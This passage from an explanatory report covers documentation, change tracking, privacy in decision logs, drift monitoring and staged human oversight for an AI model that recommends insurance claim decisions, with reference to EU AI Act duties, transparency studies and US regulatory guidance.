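The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the insurer rents, are already in force. Steptoe points out that the July 2026 amendments did not defer them. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a single Model Documentation Form that serves both purposes. The form covers the model's name and release date, its architecture and size, its intended uses, how the developer trained it and on what kinds of data, and the computing power and energy used. It marks which items go to the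 EU's AI Office, which to national authorities and which to companies that build on the model. Developers that sign the code agree to update the form and keep earlier versions for ten years.

An insurer that built its own claims tool around a rented model is probably entitled to the information and should ask for it. But the code is voluntary, and according to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. The form also describes a model, so it can't show which prompt the insurer used on 9 March.

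### How good the published records are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports a decline in 2025, but it appears to rely on the same index and so doesn't separately confirm the result.

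The fall is less dramatic than it looks, partly because the researchers made the test harder. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies that had not submitted one. Scores also partly reflect effort, since they rose by almost ten points on average after companies had a chance to respond. The index is good evidence that disclosure in 2025 was poor and very uneven, but weaker evidence of how much it had worsened.

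Some individual answers are more useful to the insurer than the totals. At least six companies, among them Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions. Without one, a customer may not be able to tell which version it is using or how long that version will be available. The insurer has less reason to worry that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, because it does not need those facts.

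All 13 companies published a change log, but the question was only whether a log existed, not whether it listed every change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes to hosted models, none confirmed one. A week with no entries in a provider's change log is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for public information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent missed relevant information on eight questions per company and found more than the human team on 13. It was best at finding facts scattered over many web pages, but people still had to discard results that only looked relevant. An insurer could use an agent the same way to collect what its provider has published.

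Studies of model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share downloadable models, also find large gaps. In July 2022, only 21,902 of the site's 55,280 models (40%) had a non-empty card, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the information was often vague and that the most popular models in its Hugging Face sample were documented no more fully than the rest. By 2024, most models with many downloads had a card, though *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found the content uneven across 32,111 of them. The same study added detailed cards to 42 popular models and found a moderate association with more downloads, so developers may have some commercial reason to write them.

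The newest figures are from *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which examined 100 cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and test metrics, and about 60% listed uses for which the model is unsuitable. Fewer than 20% gave details on how to interpret the model's output or workings. Developers seem to document the information they already have and leave out much of what a deployer needs to decide whether the model suits its work.

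These studies all measure what is missing, and none measures how often a complete card is out of date. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) discusses a study that recommends adding a section on versions to documentation standards, which would at least let readers notice that a card describes an older model.

### Records that go out of date

The main objection to this documentation is that the system changes faster than anyone updates the documents. Suppose the insurer changes a prompt, a setting or a policy wording twice a month. If it reviews its system record once a year, the record is accurate for only about two weeks of the year. Participants in the NIST workshops also asked how to keep documentation current as the system changes. Rao and colleagues report the question but give no established answer.

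The best available way to keep the record accurate is to make updating it part of the release. The software that installs a new prompt can block the installation until the change log has an entry with the reason, the test results and the approver's name. It can then copy the version names and settings into the system record, so that nobody has to type them. Every night, another program can compare the hashes of the live prompt and settings with those in the record, and alert the record keeper if they differ. This would also catch a prompt change that an insider made outside the release process.

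This works well for facts that software can read, but less well for judgments. If a new version handles second-language claims better, a program can't tell that the list of known weaknesses is out of date. If the release form requires a new paragraph each time, busy staff may paste in the old one. It is better to require a person to rewrite the list only when the test results have changed.

A change by the provider doesn't pass through the insurer's release process. When an alarm from the detector for unannounced changes is confirmed, the insurer should enter it in the change log as a suspected change, with the date of the last normal reading. An auditor who later examines a claim from that week will know that the model identifier may be misleading.

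### Privacy and detailed logs

The text needed to reconstruct every claim is cheap to store. At 50 kilobytes an entry, 10,000 claims a month come to about 6 gigabytes a year. But the entries may include claimants' illnesses, bank details and the dates when a house was empty. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs among the places where private data can leak, and note that each place needs its own protection. Controls on the claims database do not protect a copy of a claimant's letter in the log.

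Removing names from records only partly protects privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Chan and colleagues that timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify a person even when the identifier reveals nothing. They also cite research on chatbot conversations in which tools for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive content. For example, an entry about a pipe that burst above the village bakery while the owner was having chemotherapy could identify the owner without giving a name.

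The insurer can reduce the risk by storing less. The plumber's report is already in the claim file, so the log needs only its reference number and hash. The insurer can also let only auditors open full entries, show engineers versions with names replaced by codes, and have the software record who opened what. The handler's recorded time of 40 seconds is personal data too, and the insurer should use it only for purposes that staff know about.

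The longer the insurer keeps log entries, the more of them a breach could expose, but once an entry is deleted, nobody can reconstruct the decision it recorded. Keeping entries for three years means holding 360,000 at any time, compared with 60,000 if the insurer deletes them after six months. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full entry until the customer's deadline for complaining or suing has passed, and longer only if a dispute is open. The insurer has to keep the claim file as long as the log entry, because nobody can tell from a hash what the document said. It can delete click records after a few months. For long-term statistics, it can keep the version, the verdict and the audited outcome without the claim number. The AI Act does not override data protection law here, so the insurer needs a lawful reason for each retention period.

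Sensitive data for checking whether the model treats groups differently should stay out of the decision log. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which exceptionally allows deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect bias that is likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Under the text on EUR-Lex, deployers may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate. They must control and document access, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A separate file that a few auditors use for one study fits these conditions much better than a permanent field in every log entry.

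### What complete records cannot settle

A decision log records what the model did with the claims it received, but many questions about its behaviour concern what it would have done if the inputs had been different. The log can show that the model received a broker's email calling the customer a serial complainer and then recommended refusal, but only a test on the same claim without the remark can show whether it changed the recommendation. Similarly, a log from a year without floods can't show how the model handles flood claims.

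Similarly, a signature on a test report shows who took responsibility for the test, but the test may still have been too easy. If it included no second-language claims, the insurer could have a complete, signed and dated file for a model that gets a fifth of those claims wrong.

Good records make such tests easier. If the same version is still available, the auditors can take last year's logged claims, change one detail in each and compare the new output with the stored one. They can also test the records by picking 20 claims from a year ago and trying to answer the seven questions in the table for each. If they fail on three, the true failure rate could be from about 5% to 36%. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to justify looking for the missing information before it is needed in a legal dispute.

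## Running the monitoring over time

An auditor who reconstructs a year-old claim can explain a mistake, but the customer has already lived with it for a year. To find mistakes sooner, the insurer has to run its tests at fixed times and have someone read the results and act on them. The frequencies, readers and thresholds given so far for each measurement fit into one timetable. The thresholds are again only examples.

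| When | What runs | Who reads it | What raises an alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | Saved requests that test whether the model has changed | System owner | Running total above 8, confirmed with new replies | Review |
| Every night | Comparison of the live prompt and settings with the approved ones | Record keeper | Any difference that nobody approved | Rollback of the prompt or setting |
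| Every week | Mix of claims, share of refusals, share of recommendations accepted | Claims analyst | Stability index above 0.1, or acceptance 3 points from normal | Review |
| Every month | 200 audited files and 60 planted errors | Head of claims and system owner | 24 wrong files, or 13 or fewer planted errors caught | Review; restriction if another sample confirms it |
| Every quarter | Extra second-language claims, explanation tests, 20 old claims reconstructed from the log | Auditors and compliance | A group's error rate at 1.5 times the overall rate, or a failed pass mark | Restriction |
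| After every change | The 500-claim suite, then a shadow run | System owner | Any requirement not met | No release, or rollback |
| Every year | The 200-claim test, the staff survey, a practice shutdown | Head of claims | Handlers accept 20 points more of the wrong recommendations | Fewer claims per handler, more feedback |

During a review, the system keeps running, and a named person has until a fixed date to look for the cause. A restriction hides the recommendations for some claims, such as flood claims, so handlers decide those alone. A rollback restores an earlier version, prompt or setting, and a shutdown hides every recommendation.

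The first response should depend on how much harm the fault could do during the investigation. The insurer handles 2,500 claims during a review of five working days. If the model's error rate has risen from 8% to 12%, it makes 100 extra wrong recommendations, and handlers who catch 35% of errors accept 65 of them. The insurer could set a limit in advance, say 50 extra wrong decisions, and restrict the system before investigating whenever the number might exceed that limit. The rule is crude, but it means people don't have to negotiate one during an emergency.

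Shutting down the model can also harm customers. Handlers have 24 minutes for each claim when the model helps them. If they need 30 minutes without it, the 25 handlers can decide 8,000 claims a month, and the other 2,000 customers have to wait. The plan should therefore set out which claims go first and where extra staff would come from.

### When the right answers arrive late

The monthly audit is the only one of these checks that measures whether the model's advice on current claims was right, and the claims it covers are already several weeks old. Other industries wait longer for this information. Banks typically take 30 to 180 days to learn whether a suspected fraud was real and one to three years to learn how a loan turned out, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026).

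Early results can mislead if the insurer compares months in which customers have had different amounts of time to appeal. Suppose that by the end of June it has reversed 60 of January's 2,000 refusals on appeal and 20 of May's. January's customers have had five months to appeal, but May's have had only one. If the insurer had reversed only 12 of January's refusals after one month, May is the worse month despite its lower total. Appeals also don't reveal wrong approvals, because customers have no reason to appeal when their claims are paid.

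While it waits, the insurer can watch signals that don't require the right answer. Solozobov sorts them into seven kinds, which would look roughly like this at the insurer:

| Signal | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming cases | Shares of water, fire and theft claims | A change in the right answer for claims that look the same |
| Model's output | Share of refusals | New errors in both directions that cancel out |
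| Model's certainty | Probability behind each verdict | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | A second model decides the same claims | Mistakes that both models make |
| Workload | Overrides, files sent to a senior handler | Slow change within the normal range |
| Early outcomes | Appeals in the first 30 days | Wrong approvals, and customers who never appeal |
| Estimated answers | Another model guesses which recommendations are wrong | Decline in the second model |

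### Measuring a change in the mix of claims

The population stability index (PSI) is the customary measure for the first two signals. The insurer sorts its claims into categories and compares each category's share now with its share at approval:

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 70% of claims at approval were for water damage and 30% for everything else, and the shares are now 60% and 40%:

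(0.60 − 0.70) × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70) + (0.40 − 0.30) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.015 + 0.029 = 0.044

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.2 or 0.25 as a large shift, so 0.044 counts as stable. The share of water claims would have to fall to just under 55% before the index passed 0.1.

These cut-offs are conventions with no fixed relation to harm. If the model is wrong on 5% of water claims and 15% of the others, the shift to 60/40 raises its overall error rate from 8% to 9%, or 100 more wrong recommendations a month. If the shares had moved to 80/20 instead, the PSI would have been higher (0.054), although the error rate would have fallen to 7%. The insurer can get a more useful number by multiplying each category's new share by the error rate that auditors last measured for it and adding the results. This projected error rate shows the harm in the example, but it is reliable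 only if the model still performs as well within each category as before.

A significance test would be worse than the PSI for this purpose. With 10,000 claims in each month, a fall in water claims from 70% to 68% is highly significant (p is about 0.002) but adds only about 20 wrong recommendations. Solozobov cites research by Eck and colleagues on supply chain models in which every such test gave a highly significant result, but none of the results mattered in practice.

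The opposite problem occurs in small groups. If the insurer sorts 125 second-language claims a week into ten equally common categories and compares them with 500 from the month of approval, the PSI will exceed 0.1 about one week in three by chance alone. The insurer should pool several weeks of claims or use fewer categories.

The choice of reference month also matters. If the share of water claims falls by one percentage point a month, comparing each month with the previous one gives a PSI of about 0.0005 and never raises an alarm. Comparing each month with the approval month gives a PSI that passes 0.2 after 22 months. The insurer should keep the approval month as its reference until auditors have measured the error rate on the new mix of claims, and then record who changed the reference and why.

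### Failures that leave every signal unchanged

To find out what such signals detect, Solozobov trained a simple credit model on 2008 loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and applied it unchanged to the next ten years of loans. The data cover 1.37 million loans. The four available signals were the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of borrowers' details, the model's uncertainty, and the change in how its confidence was distributed.

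Solozobov then deliberately damaged the data. One version had random noise added to borrowers' income, debt ratio and use of credit. Another had the same noise and up to 20% of the outcomes reversed, so that some repaid loans counted as defaults and some defaults as repaid. A third had no noise but up to 25% of the outcomes reversed.

The noise raised the PSI of borrowers' details by as much as 1.84. Reversing outcomes, even a quarter of them, left all four signals identical to those from the undamaged data. This was expected, since the signals don't use outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result more as a check on the software than as a discovery. It is still a good way to show a manager that a green dashboard doesn't mean the model works.

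The same thing could happen to the insurer if a court ruled that its exclusion for slow leaks doesn't apply to pipes hidden inside walls. The claims would look the same, and the model would keep refusing them. If the ruling made 300 previously correct refusals a month wrong, the error rate would rise from 8% to 11% without any change in the mix of claims, the share of refusals or the model's confidence. A second model without information about the ruling would give the same answers as the first, so only a person who knew about the ruling and read the files would notice the errors.

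Solozobov combined the four signals into one severity score. On the undamaged data, the score was "low" in 2009 and 2010 and "critical" in every year from 2011 to 2018. Some of those ratings may have been deserved, because the share of loans that defaulted rose from 13% to 25% over the decade. But a score that stays at "critical" for eight years can't alert anyone to a new fault. The added noise changed the combined score in only one year, 2011. In 2013 it moved two of the four signals closer to normal, because the model appeared more certain of its answers.

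Solozobov describes the set-up as a stress test, and a lender that retrained its model regularly would get fewer alarms. Solozobov also argues that the combined score supports a graduated response, but a score that jumps from "low" to "critical" in one year leaves little room for one. The insurer would do better to watch the signals separately and use them to decide which files to open. If flood claims double, for example, auditors could add 50 flood files to that month's sample.

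### Loosening oversight in stages

New uses of a model need closer checks than established ones, so the timetable should also depend on how much evidence there is. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that follows this principle. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

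The early stages are good at finding common mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake for one patient in 200, and the physician always recognises it. The chance that the physician sees none among the first 100 patients is 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰), but among the first 500 it is 8%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 still has a 61% chance of reaching the last stage unseen.

From then on, detection depends on the size of the sample:

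Chance that a sample contains no mistake = (1 − error rate)^(sample size)

If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, the results would be:

| Mistakes | Missed in one week | Missed for a whole year | Average wait until one appears in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 0.5% | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 35% | 50 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 90% | Almost 10 years |

These figures assume the reviewer catches every mistake. A physician who catches half of them would take about twice as long to find the first one. Reviewers who see mostly correct work are also prone to the same overreliance as claims handlers.

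Choosing which prescriptions to check helps more than checking slightly more of them. If all the one-in-1,000 mistakes occur in a recognisable tenth of cases, such as patients who take several other medicines, the rate in that group is 1%. Taking ten of the 20 weekly prescriptions from that group shortens the average wait from 50 weeks to about ten. The other ten should still be chosen at random, in case the physician is wrong about where the risk lies.

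Becker's describes the Utah stages as depending on the number of patients. The insurer could copy the idea for a new type of claim, such as house fires, but it should add a condition on results. For the first 100 fire claims, a second handler would decide each one without seeing the recommendation. For the next 400, auditors would review every decision within a week, and after that the ordinary monthly sample would be enough. The insurer would move to the next stage only if the number of wrong refusals stayed below a limit, and would go back a stage after a new model version or a confirmed alarm.

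Each successful stage also creates pressure to allow more. An earlier Utah pilot by the company Doctronic covers only renewals, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment. Drug Topics (2026) reports that in the pilot's later phases the AI will decide alone, although prescriptions will still name a Doctronic physician. The name shows who is liable, and the company accepts liability, but it is not evidence that a physician looked at the case. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello warns that approval for one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first envisioned. By then Utah had also allowed another company to renew some psychiatric medications, and the acne pilot has since added new prescriptions.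 Results from renewals are weak evidence about first prescriptions, even though each extension may be sensible.

### Legal duties in late 2026

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deadline is between two and 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). A slow decline in accuracy might never cause a reportable incident, so a provider that only waited for incidents would do much less than Article 72 requires.

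It is uncertain whether these two articles already apply, for the same reason as with the right to an explanation in Article 86. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert, in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, treats them as having applied to providers of AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. A provider with a dangerous product already on sale would be unwise to rely on the argument that no system is legally high-risk yet.

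The original Act also provided for a standard template for the monitoring plan. The amendments replaced it with guidance from the Commission, according to the legislative summary site BILL. The Council of the EU says the change is meant to allow more flexibility. It also leaves providers with less to copy. For incidents, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) includes a draft form that providers can practise with.

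The claims model is probably not high-risk, so neither article is likely to bind its provider in this use. Article 4 does apply to the insurer, though the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened its wording. It now requires all deployers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Showing handlers the planted errors they missed would be a reasonable part of those measures.

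In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. This requirement has the same weakness as incident reporting in Europe. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which signs should trigger a closer look and how users' behaviour affects results. Its questions are similar to the insurer's, though the request creates no duties.

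American banks long followed SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 on managing the risk of wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still recommends ongoing monitoring and "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's output with what actually happened. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and change quickly, so it would not cover a bank's version of the claims model.

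The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. It suggests judging a system more by the possible consequences of failure than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework does suggest that monitoring cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. The calculation for the weekly sample shows how hard it is to catch such events.

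The OCC's framework also distinguishes a person who approves each output before use from one who watches the system and can intervene. The insurer's handlers currently approve each output. If the insurer let the model pay claims under €500 by itself, handlers would only watch and be able to intervene on those claims, and the monthly audit would have to provide the check that their decisions provide now.

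### Why monitoring programmes fail

With so few binding rules, many organisations do less monitoring than this timetable sets out. Some of the best figures come from a 2023 national survey of American hospitals, analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025). Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to run these checks. The figures are an imperfect measure of monitoring after launch, because a hospital that checked its model only once, before using it, could also answer yes. They are also three years old and self-reported, so the share of hospitals that monitor continuously today could be higher or lower.

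An organisation that does monitor may still stop reading its alarms. The insurer reduced this risk by considering false alarms when it chose its thresholds. The hourly test gives about one false alarm every two years, the audit one in 30 months and the planted errors one in 50 months, or about one a year in total. The weekly signals are more likely to be a nuisance. The claims analyst should record what each alarm led to. If ten in a row from the same signal led to nothing, the analyst should change the threshold or drop the signal, because people will otherwise ignore it.

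Targets can distort the results in subtler ways. If the head of claims has to keep the catch rate for planted errors above 35%, the easiest way is to plant errors that are easier to spot. An auditor under pressure to report fewer than 24 wrong files may count the last few doubtful ones as correct. The insurer can make this harder by having software draw the audit sample and having the tests set by people whose own results don't depend on them. It can also compare measures that should move together. If handlers' catch rate rises from 35% to 60% on planted errors but stays near 31% in the blind reviews, the planted errors have probably become easier.

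Monitoring takes a moderate amount of staff time for this insurer. If each audit takes 40 minutes, auditing 200 files a month takes 1,600 hours a year. Preparing and running the planted-error tests might take 600 hours, and the quarterly tests, yearly tests and work on new versions might take another 700. The total of 2,900 hours is about one and a half full-time jobs, or 6% of the 48,000 hours that handlers work.

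Auditing is harder for a smaller insurer, because the precision of a sample depends much more on how many files auditors open than on how many claims there are. With 1,000 claims a month, the same programme would take about 60% as many hours as handling the claims. The insurer could audit 50 files a month and judge the results every four months, though it would then discover faults later, or it could pool its results with other insurers that use the same model. It can keep the nightly comparison of settings and the hourly test of the model, since software does nearly all of that work.

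A provider may share too little for the insurer to explain what it finds. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may not receive a provider's code, data or methods, but still recommends that they monitor the provider's model and compare its output with outcomes. Most of the insurer's timetable likewise needs no help from the provider. A provider may in turn rely on its customers for data about live performance, and will learn little if they refuse to share it, as a bank may for good privacy reasons. The two sides can agree in the contract to share aggregate figures, such as error rates by type of case, that reveal nothing about any individual.

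The most serious failure is an alarm that everyone believes but nobody has the authority to act on. The Federal Reserve uses "effective challenge" to mean criticism by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about change. The insurer's head of claims has the standing but not the independence, because a shutdown would add 2,000 delayed claims a month to her own figures. The system owner should therefore be able to suspend the model without her consent, and somebody outside both departments, such as the chief risk officer, should decide when to restart it.

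Alarms may also go unanswered because people are away, asleep or afraid of overreacting. The insurer can plan for this by having the software hide the recommendations if nobody has answered a confirmed alarm within one working day, and keep them hidden until someone does. With about one false alarm a year, unnecessary stops would be rare. The yearly practice shutdown should include this step, because an untested stop control may not work or may be assigned to an employee who has left.
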